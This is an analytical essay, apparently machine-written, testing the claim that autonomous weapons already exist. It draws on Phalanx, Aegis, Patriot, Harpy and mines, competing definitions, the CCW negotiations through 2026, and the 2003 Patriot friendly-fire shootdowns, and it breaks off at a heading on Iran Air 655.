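# Do Autonomous Weapons Already Exist? The Argument from Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot, Harpy and Mines

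## The argument and the weapons it cites

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means determining which target to attack, and engaging means attacking it. Human rights groups have asked since 2012 for a treaty against such weapons, which they call killer robots, and governments have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A common reply is that such weapons have existed for decades and the world has lived with them quite well. Since 1980 warships have carried guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles without an order. More than a dozen countries own missile defences with an automatic mode, and Israel makes a drone that searches for a radar and dives into it.

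Writers often classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of choosing a target and attacking it. With a person in the loop, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what that person has chosen. With a person on the loop, a human-supervised autonomous weapon chooses and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can watch or intervene. These categories don't measure how intelligent the machine is. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that a mine and a toaster both run on a simple mechanical switch with the human out of the loop.

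### What the campaigners asked for

The public campaign for a ban began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the 50-page report *Losing Humanity*. The report called on all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument and national laws. It stated that these weapons "do not yet exist" and cited experts who thought they could be 20 to 30 years away. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator, to demand a "preemptive and comprehensive ban". The model for the ban was the CCW's protocol on permanently blinding lasers, which Human Rights Watch's *Ramp Up Action to Ban Killer Robots* (2015) cited as proof that states can outlaw a weapon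 before it reaches the battlefield.

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, also gave Human Rights Watch some encouragement. The organisation read it as requiring a human in the loop whenever a weapon uses lethal force. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists this requirement among the myths about the subject, since US policy has never contained it.

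### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the reply to the campaigners runs like this:

1. Armed forces already field weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.
2. No definition catches the weapons the campaigners fear and spares the ones in service.
3. The weapons in service have operated for decades without serious objection.
4. Therefore a preemptive ban misframes the issue, since it treats as a future danger something that states already own and accept.

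The conclusion depends on every premise. If a definition could separate a ship's missile defence from a robot that hunts soldiers, a treaty could ban the robot, allow the missile defence and still be preemptive. The missile defence's long record would have no bearing on that ban. And if the weapons already in service had caused serious problems, their long use would be an argument for rules.

Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, has made the case at most length. In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016), he accuses the Campaign of inciting a moral panic, a sociologists' term for public alarm out of proportion to its cause. He argues that the Campaign projects visions of killer robots into an indeterminate future to stir up discussion and then a ban, while the capability that ought to worry people, a weapon's ability to select and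 engage targets by itself, has been in use since 1980 and is now in use in over thirty countries. He grants that the panic worked as marketing, but argues that it left the Campaign unable to say which current systems its ban would include, and he blames that confusion for the stalled talks at the CCW. This seems too much to blame on one coalition, since the CCW works by consensus and any state that wants to keep its options open can stall the talks on its own.

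The charge has some force, though. *Losing Humanity* classed missile-defence guns and Israel's Iron Dome as "automatic", a step short of autonomous, because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting. But Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. A few pages later it quoted the writer Peter Singer on C-RAM, a gun that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, whose operator has half a second to overrule it. By the organisation's own test, C-RAM looks very much like a fully autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz had made a similar complaint a year before Jenks, writing that activists had yet to clarify exactly what they wanted to ban.

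Jenks's argument is weaker where it relies on the lack of controversy. The summary of his talk *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes* at the University of Oxford states that more than 30 militaries have used such systems "largely without controversy for three decades", but it describes the systems as defensive and anti-materiel, meaning that they attack objects. The acceptance he cites therefore covers only a narrow kind of use. He knows this, and instead of a ban he proposes a moratorium on weapons designed primarily to target people. In an interview three years before the article, SMU's *Skynet is already here*, he called a ban "unrealistic, belated and short-sighted" and added that defensive autonomous systems had already killed people by mistake. His examples were two Patriot shootdowns, which he placed in two different Gulf wars although both happened in 2003, and a South African "robot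 cannon" that malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers. The two statements are compatible if the deaths are treated as accidents of the sort that any weapon produces, but then he is claiming only that nobody campaigned against these systems, which is weaker than claiming that they did no harm.

Some of the ban's supporters now accept the argument's first premise, that autonomous weapons already exist, but reject its conclusion. The Dutch peace organisation PAX has campaigned against killer robots for years. Its *Increasing Complexity* (2023) grants that autonomous weapons "have been around for years", names two ship guns among them, and accepts that these raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise states that autonomous weapons are "not new", but recommends that Congress require a minimum of human involvement by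 law, on the ground that modern AI is spreading into many more kinds of operation than the older, bounded systems covered.

### Scharre's inventory

Much of the factual material in this debate goes back to Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons. In a 2015 paper, he and Horowitz counted at least 30 nations with human-supervised defences, a figure Scharre (2018) repeated in *Army of None*. The paper describes the 30 nations in one place as using such systems and in another as either using or developing them. South Africa seems to be on the list because of a vehicle-protection system that its maker still expected to introduce in 2015. Jenks's version, over thirty countries since 1980, combines the count with the year the first of the American ship guns went to sea, but nobody has shown that thirty countries had such weapons then.

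The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found a higher number, with automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) traces the technology to the Mark 56, an American fire-control system of the Second World War, whose operating principle has not changed since. SIPRI's map also covers "semi-automatic" systems, so the 89 may include countries whose weapons fire only when a person approves. The first premise holds whether the right figure is 30 or 89, because either is a large number of states that own weapons of this type.

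Scharre and Horowitz qualify their inventory with limits that people who cite the number tend to omit. The supervised systems defend occupied ships, vehicles and bases, and they target missiles, rockets and aircraft, not people on the ground. Operators monitor the systems in real time from the same ship or base, so they can physically shut off the hardware even if the software fails or an enemy hacks it. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that an operator may be too slow to prevent a first mistaken shot, but can prevent later ones.

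Scharre thinks these limits defeat the inference from old weapons to new ones. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejects the remark that "we already have this with an Aegis", the US Navy's ship-defence system. He says the comparable act would be to switch an Aegis ship to its most automatic setting, point it at enemy territory, send the whole crew ashore and hope for the best. The 2015 paper says a definition that covers wide swathes of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong" because it misses what is new about future ones. For the same reason, a rule that would outlaw weapons in wide use for decades without significant concerns almost certainly misses its mark.

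### Guns and interceptors that fire in seconds

The clearest case is Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on a swivelling mount, with its own radar and computer. About 25 navies had it by 2015. The U.S. Navy says it autonomously performs every step from search to "kill assessment", the check on whether the target has been destroyed.

A search antenna detects objects and sends the bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude of each to the computer. According to SIPRI, the computer then checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a lower and an upper limit. An object that meets all three criteria becomes a target. The mount turns toward it, and at about 8 km a second antenna with a much narrower view takes over the tracking. At about 2 km the gun either opens fire or recommends firing to the operator, depending on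 the mode the crew has set. It fires 75 rounds a second, and the radar tracks both the bullets and the target so that the computer can correct the aim.

None of the three tests identifies the object. Phalanx cannot query an aircraft to learn whether it is friendly, and the crew influences classification mainly by adjusting the speed limits. During a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS *El Paso* hit a target drone and then fired on it again as it fell, because the falling drone still met the criteria. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, locked on to a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had launched against Iraqi missiles, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Neither accident led to a campaign against ship guns, which supports Jenks, but the accidents suggest that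 the lack of "serious objection" reflects limited publicity more than it shows that the guns are safe.

The case for automatic fire rests on how little time the crew has. An anti-ship missile flying at about 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, crosses the Phalanx gun's effective range of about 1.5 km in 5 seconds. The bullets leave the barrels at 1,100 metres a second and take more than a second to reach the edge of that range. Counting from 8 km away, the crew has about 27 seconds, so an alert operator could in principle approve one engagement against one missile, but not against several missiles or one flying three times as fast. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives the same reason for the automatic modes of the larger systems, which is that a salvo can exceed people's capacity to respond. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of USS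 *Gravely* in the Red Sea, a little over 5 seconds away at 300 metres a second, before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

With so little time, an operator can mostly use the veto only to stop the next burst. The main decision comes earlier, when a commander turns the automatic mode on or leaves it off. In 1987, the crew of USS *Stark* had left its Phalanx in standby because they didn't expect an attack, and two Iraqi missiles killed 37 of them.

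Operators have even less time on land. Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank, and SIPRI describes the interval as too short for a person to authorise or even supervise the shot. One German model reacts in under a millisecond. The crew can switch the system off, so Scharre and Horowitz classify it as a human-supervised weapon, but the supervision is nominal at the moment of firing. These systems are also an exception to the untroubled record. The United States pioneered them but as late as 2017 had never formally fielded one. SIPRI lists the danger to civilians and friendly troops among the apparent reasons, so a military itself seems to have had a serious objection.

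Aegis and Patriot fire missiles at longer range, and their crews have more choice of mode. Aegis, in service since 1983, links a warship's radar, computers and weapons in one combat system for attack and defence. Such air defences detect objects by radar and classify them mainly by trajectory and speed. To protect airliners, crews enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark out zones where the system may engage. Many missile defences can also send a coded query that friendly aircraft answer, but an aircraft that doesn't answer is not necessarily hostile. According to SIPRI, the US Navy reserves the full automatic mode of Aegis for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. In the other modes people decide whether to fire, as the crew of USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner.

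Patriot, the US Army's land-based counterpart, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work with the system as an army engineering psychologist. In both modes, the radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew adds what it knows from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode. Hawley criticises the automatic mode as nearly all or nothing, with very few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it is under way.

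A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and nobody would have objected to a mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, and Hawley judged its algorithms too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases reliably there. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode at all. Crews first used it in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scuds, because intercepting a tactical ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step.

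So the years a weapon has spent in service overstate the time it has spent firing by itself. Scharre made a similar point about the whole class of weapons at the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* event, where he said that people are in the loop most of the time and that a ship does not sail around in peacetime with its gun on full automatic. For most of the "three decades without controversy", then, the automatic mode was switched off.

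### Harpy, which nobody supervises

Israel's Harpy is a better example for the first premise. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that flies a search pattern over a wide area. When its sensor picks up a radar signal that meets its criteria, it dives into the radar and explodes, without a human approving the attack. *Losing Humanity* listed Harpy among the precursors, in a group of weapons over which "humans still retain control". That description is hard to reconcile with how Harpy works, and Scharre and Horowitz class it as fully autonomous.

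They explain why by comparing Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars and can't be recalled after launch. HARM has a range of 90 km and a speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy covers up to 500 km at no more than 185 km/h, which gives it at least 2.7 hours. Even if it takes an hour to reach its patrol area, it has more than an hour and a half left to search. A pilot has to know of a radar before firing a HARM, because a missile fired in no particular direction will run out of fuel before it finds anything. This makes HARM a homing munition, a weapon that steers itself to a target a person has already chosen. Whoever launches a Harpy needs only to suspect that there are radars somewhere in the region. The sensors and software of the two may be equally simple, but Harpy can search for longer and over a greater distance.

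That changes what the person launching the weapon can judge. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre observes that the HARM pilot can consider whether a particular radar is in a city, close to civilians, while the Harpy operator can consider only whether attacking radars in the region is acceptable in general. Harpy also searches for far longer and over a far larger area, so it has more chances to encounter something its seeker mistakes for an enemy radar, and operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. The damage is limited because each Harpy carries one warhead and can destroy only one target. Scharre worries about a reusable drone with the same freedom and multiple missiles, which could repeat the error until it had no missiles left.

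Weapons like this have been rare, partly for practical reasons. In the 1980s the US Navy had a Tomahawk missile that flew a search pattern to find Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but it withdrew the missile in the 1990s. Navy people told Scharre that they had never quite known when to use it, because a ship carries few of these expensive, single-use missiles and they saw little reason to fire one without knowing where the enemy was. Two other American designs, for hunting tanks and radars, never entered service. Writers on autonomy usually leave mines out, as does the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, but Scharre and Horowitz make an exception for sea mines that release a homing torpedo when a ship passes. Russia and China had one such mine, the PMK-2, in service in 2015.

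In February 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no operational loitering munition of this kind except Harpy. By 2018, five countries had bought Harpy and China had reportedly built a copy, Scharre wrote in *Meet the New Robot Army* (The Wall Street Journal, 2018). The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, published *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), which records more producers from outside the traditional leaders (the United States, Western Europe, Israel and South Korea), including China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe. It also finds that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry is adding autonomous functions to its weapons.

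## What counts as an autonomous weapon

The argument's second premise is that no definition covers the weapons the campaigners fear without also covering ones already in service. Five weapons are enough to test it: a homing torpedo that a submarine fires at a ship, the Phalanx gun, Harpy, a landmine, and a quadcopter that searches an area for people and attacks those it finds. The first four are old, while the quadcopter is close to what the campaigners have in mind.

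### Four definitions

The US Defense Department's "select and engage" definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so Phalanx qualifies even with a sailor at the console. The 2023 revision replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator". This changed little because, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

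The department classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes homing munitions, and also missiles that find their target only after launch, provided the crew fires them so that the chosen target will probably be the only one in the seeker's range when it switches on.

Scharre and Horowitz tightened this definition in 2015. They define an autonomous weapon as one intended to select and engage targets "where a human has not decided those specific ...". This shifts attention from the machine to the person's decision. A captain who fires a torpedo has decided to sink a particular ship, even if the torpedo can steer itself. Someone who launches a Harpy has decided only that radars in some region are fair targets. The word "intended" keeps a homing missile from counting as autonomous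 merely because it went astray.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons more broadly. Its 2016 definition covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC added in 2021 that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so its user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The ICRC accepts that this makes a mine a rudimentary autonomous weapon.

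Britain used a much stricter definition, which no weapon in service met. In doctrine published in 2011 and 2017, its Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on its own course of action. It called a machine that followed predefined rules "automated".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that a definition like this describes "the empty set". He objected mainly on the practical ground that negotiators can narrow a ban by adding conditions to a broad definition, but conditions are no use if nothing meets the definition. The British threshold also made the government's promise never to develop autonomous weapons easy to keep, because the promise ruled out only weapons that may never exist. In 2016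 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, turned down a request from AI researchers to consider a ban, saying that fully autonomous systems "do not yet exist". Human Rights Watch had used the same words four years earlier to argue that a ban was urgent.

Russell was less accurate about the American and UN definitions. He said they concern weapons that engage human targets, but the American one covers targets of any kind, so it includes Phalanx. In its final report, *Proceed with Caution* (2023), the Lords committee asked the government to adopt a workable definition, and the government declined.

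| Definition | Homing torpedo | Phalanx | Harpy | Landmine | Quadcopter that searches for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | No, semi-autonomous | Yes | Yes | Exempt from the directive | Yes |
| Scharre and Horowitz | No | Yes | Yes | Usually left out | Yes |
| ICRC | No, if a person chose the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes, a rudimentary one | Yes |
| Britain (2011 and 2017) | No | No | No | No | No |

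Every definition in the table that covers the quadcopter also covers Phalanx and Harpy. The British one excludes the weapons in service, but it also excludes the quadcopter, since a drone can pick out a human shape by following rules. Judging by these four definitions, the second premise is right. But all four depend on how much the machine does without a person rather than on what it attacks, which is the most obvious difference between a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that hunts people.

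### How much a definition should catch

In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof defines an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". She finds that armed forces already use such weapons, though nearly everyone then assumed otherwise. She infers that the weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that a ban is unlikely to succeed. This is close to the argument's conclusion, but she treats the fact that states already own these weapons as a reason to regulate them.

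In 2012 Human Rights Watch answered by calling the ship guns and missile defences "precursors". This describes a trend, and it works as a reply only if there is a line between a precursor and an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's line, between automatic and autonomous, is uncomfortably close to the British one, and a quadcopter that follows a few simple rules might count as automatic and therefore harmless.

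Scharre and Horowitz's complaint about definitions that cover wide swathes of existing weapons gives the second premise less support than it may seem to, because their own definition includes the ship guns and missile defences of some 30 nations. They mainly want to exclude homing munitions, which armed forces have used since the Second World War. They argue that if every homing torpedo is an autonomous weapon, the term no longer refers to anything new.

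Mark Gubrud, a physicist who supports a ban, replied in *Semi-autonomous and on their own* (2015) that the category of semi-autonomous weapons obscures a good deal of autonomy. When a missile locks on only after launch, a person may have a target in mind, but the missile has to determine which object in front of its seeker is that target. Germany's acoustic torpedoes of 1943 already had this problem. They steered toward propeller noise, and U-boat crews had orders to dive deep and stay silent after firing one, in case it homed in on their own boat. A modern anti-ship missile such as the American LRASM can use its own sensors to find one ship within a group, far from anyone who could correct it.

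Gubrud seems right that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not sharp. The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" blurs it further, since a group might be three tanks in a field or every tank in a valley. If a group can be every radar in a region, then Harpy is semi-autonomous too. But a blurred line only makes the weapons near it hard to classify, and the quadcopter is clearly autonomous because nobody has chosen any of the people it attacks.

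### Why mines are usually left out

A landmine explodes without any further human decision, so it could count as autonomous under a literal reading of most definitions. Writers who leave mines out usually give three reasons: the trigger is simple, the mine stays where soldiers put it, and so they know where it will go off, though not when or under whom.

Simplicity is a poor reason to exclude mines, since nobody exempts Phalanx for applying three simple tests of speed and direction. Their fixed location is a better reason, because a person who lays a mine can judge that patch of ground more closely than a Harpy's operator can judge a region. But a mine has no comparable limit in time and may kill a farmer decades after the war, and an army that scatters mines from aircraft knows only roughly where they landed. The most important reason is probably practical, which is that mines already have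 their own CCW protocol and the Ottawa Treaty bans the anti-personnel kind.

Encapsulated torpedo mines, such as the PMK-2, are hard to classify. The minelayer knows where the capsule lies under water but not where the torpedo it releases will strike. The weapon may also distinguish between classes of target. CAPTOR, an American version from the Cold War, attacked submarines and ignored surface ships. These differences from ordinary mines justify the exception that Scharre and Horowitz make for it. A treaty that simply exempted "mines" would exempt encapsulated torpedo mines too, and would encourage manufacturers to call other weapons that wait for targets mines.

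### The American argument over terms in 2026

In the United States these distinctions became a political matter in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to change the terms of use of its model Claude, which forbade its use in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, Anthropic refused and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, discussed the dispute that October in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They argue that it was partly about the difference between the "fully autonomous weapons" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was talking about and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's term covers a ship gun from 1980,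 whereas Amodei was concerned that today's most advanced AI models are too unreliable to run a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn see no clear military benefit yet from putting a large language model in one.

They argue more broadly that autonomy is a matter of degree, although people want it to be a yes-or-no property. A weapon's autonomy depends on how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, and therefore on how people use it as well as on its technology. The lawyers and officials who apply the Pentagon's wording may prefer a smaller change. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) concludes that the definitions need an update.

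Imprecise terms can have practical effects. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Varella reports that the contract bars OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard, so the clause may restrict very little.

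Horowitz and Kahn are persuasive about the engineering, but a prohibition still needs a threshold. Lawmakers often set thresholds for matters of degree, such as speed limits. For a weapon, they could limit how long and over what area it may search, and how many times it may attack.

### The text from Geneva

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats in 2025 that whether to include existing defensive systems was one of the controversial points (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The group "characterized" these weapons, which committed governments to less than using the word "definition" would have.

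The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It does not exempt existing systems or mines, though it leaves room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. One clause recommends legal reviews when states modify "existing LAWS", which makes sense only if such weapons exist. Another states that a weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of its targets, so a navy couldn't argue that Phalanx falls outside the text on the grounds that the crew enters the speed limits for targets.

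The word "identify" is more of a problem. The chair had restored it that December, and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns Over Elements*, reports that some observers feared it would narrow the text. The clause about parameters was meant to reassure them. Their fear is reasonable if "identify" is read strictly, because Phalanx never establishes what an object is and a landmine's pressure plate identifies nothing. If the word means only that something has met the weapon's criteria, the text covers Phalanx and might even cover the mine.

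In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair asks delegates to leave alone paragraph 25, the characterisation of autonomous weapons, because it "might also still change". The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Paragraph 25 now describes weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It makes no exception for defensive systems or mines.

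In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that the late changes widened the text. "Functionally integrated" had limited it to components that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" is looser. It can cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and the closest launcher fires, so the parts that make up the autonomous weapon can vary from one attack to the next. Because the test is what the combination can do, equipment that is not itself a weapon may also count as part of one.

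The phrase about loss of life could have the opposite effect. The December draft stated that a weapon counts even if its users can use it only to destroy objects, without killing anyone. A government might now claim that a gun for shooting down uncrewed missiles is not a lethal system. The claim would be weak for Phalanx, which has accidentally killed a naval officer, and weaker still for Harpy, because the radars it attacks have crews.

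### Defining broadly and prohibiting narrowly

The second premise matters only if a treaty must ban everything it defines, and treaties don't have to. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Some governments wanted to keep such weapons, so the negotiators wrote technical conditions for them and still banned cluster munitions.

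The expert group's December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS) goes further in this direction, since it defines a large class of weapons and prohibits a small part of it. It forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects a user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. For the rest, it recommends precautions such as limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. Phalanx would easily meet such limits, because it protects one ship at short range for a few seconds at a time. A Harpy that searches for hours might need a smaller patrol area, but neither weapon would be illegal merely for being autonomous.

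The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) takes this approach explicitly. It calls draft paragraph 25 a "workable and principled definition", asks states not to narrow it, and proposes a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch once called the ship guns precursors, but it now supports starting negotiations from a text that probably includes them. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) regrets that the final report leaves out some of the progress made, but accepts it as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

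In his evidence to the Lords, Russell gave a warning about British policy that also applies to this approach. A weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is already illegal. If a treaty prohibits only such weapons, it can define thousands of systems as autonomous and ban nothing new. The draft's main prohibitions come close to that, so the dispute has moved from what an autonomous weapon is to which ones, if any, states will give up.

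The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 did not settle the question. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft decision still called for an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but that phrase was gone by half past three. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and any state can veto the result.

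## What the Patriot and Aegis accidents show

The argument's third premise is that existing autonomous weapons have served for decades without serious objection. Scharre and Horowitz made a milder claim in 2015, writing that some proposed rules would ban weapons that have shown no clear evidence of harm. By then, Aegis had been used to shoot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988, killing 290 people, and Patriot had mistakenly killed three aircrew over Iraq in 2003. Patriot's automation misidentified its targets, whereas the Aegis computer had the airliner's course and altitude right and the crew got them wrong.

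### Three incidents over Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's role was to intercept ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It shot down two aircraft in engagements meant for these permitted targets. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and it fired at the other while aiming for a ballistic missile.

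The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's operators see the computers' classifications as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review explained, so the crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile. They sent the coded identification query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

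A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too general because they had to fit many models. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it was harder for anyone with a wider view of the airspace to correct the crew. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It is less clear which mode they were using. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, while the British board described the crew launching the missile themselves. If the board is right, a person approved the shot but had little basis for refusing it.

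A day later, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US Air Force F-16, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but the US Army reported no deaths or injuries. The Defense Science Board's summary doesn't state the battery's mode or how it had classified the jet. The battery never fired, so the incident is weak evidence about automatic engagement, but it shows that a pilot can also mistake a friendly radar for a hostile one.

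After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director only meant to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode.

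The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. It found a US Navy F/A-18 there instead of a ballistic missile and killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. Neither a person nor the battery's computer had selected the F/A-18, because the computer had fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

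Patriot's error rate in the war depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly flight. Patriot engaged 11 targets, nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were against its own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 of them. Friendly flights far outnumbered the nine missiles, so even one mistake in about 20,000 flights produced a worrying share of false alarms.

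The Defense Science Board said Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, in which most of what the radar detects is hostile, but was poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. The board also blamed weak links between Patriot and other air defences, and the coded identification system, whose poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises. It still judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine enemy missiles caused damage or deaths.

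### Why the operators were poor supervisors

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory took on the question, concluded that people are very bad at this kind of work and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

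A supervisor's attention fades when nothing happens for hours. An operator who directs each engagement by hand has to keep track of what is in the air, and so has some basis for doubting the computer. With only monitoring to do, even an alert operator loses that picture and must rebuild it in the minute when a decision is due. Over months, operators also lose the skills they no longer practise. And because the system is usually right, they learn to stop checking it.

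The Army made matters worse by reducing its crews' experience and training after Patriot's apparent success in 1991. Much of the remaining training consisted of "rote drills", which prepared soldiers to carry out a procedure but not to notice when it didn't fit. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills for following other air traffic "have atrophied". Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. When he later gave it to the Army's investigators, one told him he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

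Hawley's most important conclusion for the debate on autonomous weapons is that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By his account, whether a human is on the loop or out of it depends on the crew as well as on what the equipment allows, which is the usual basis for the distinction. The same battery could therefore change category when experienced soldiers leave. Hawley adds that American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement nobody has clearly defined. In practice, he says, officials have been satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

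### Iran Air 655

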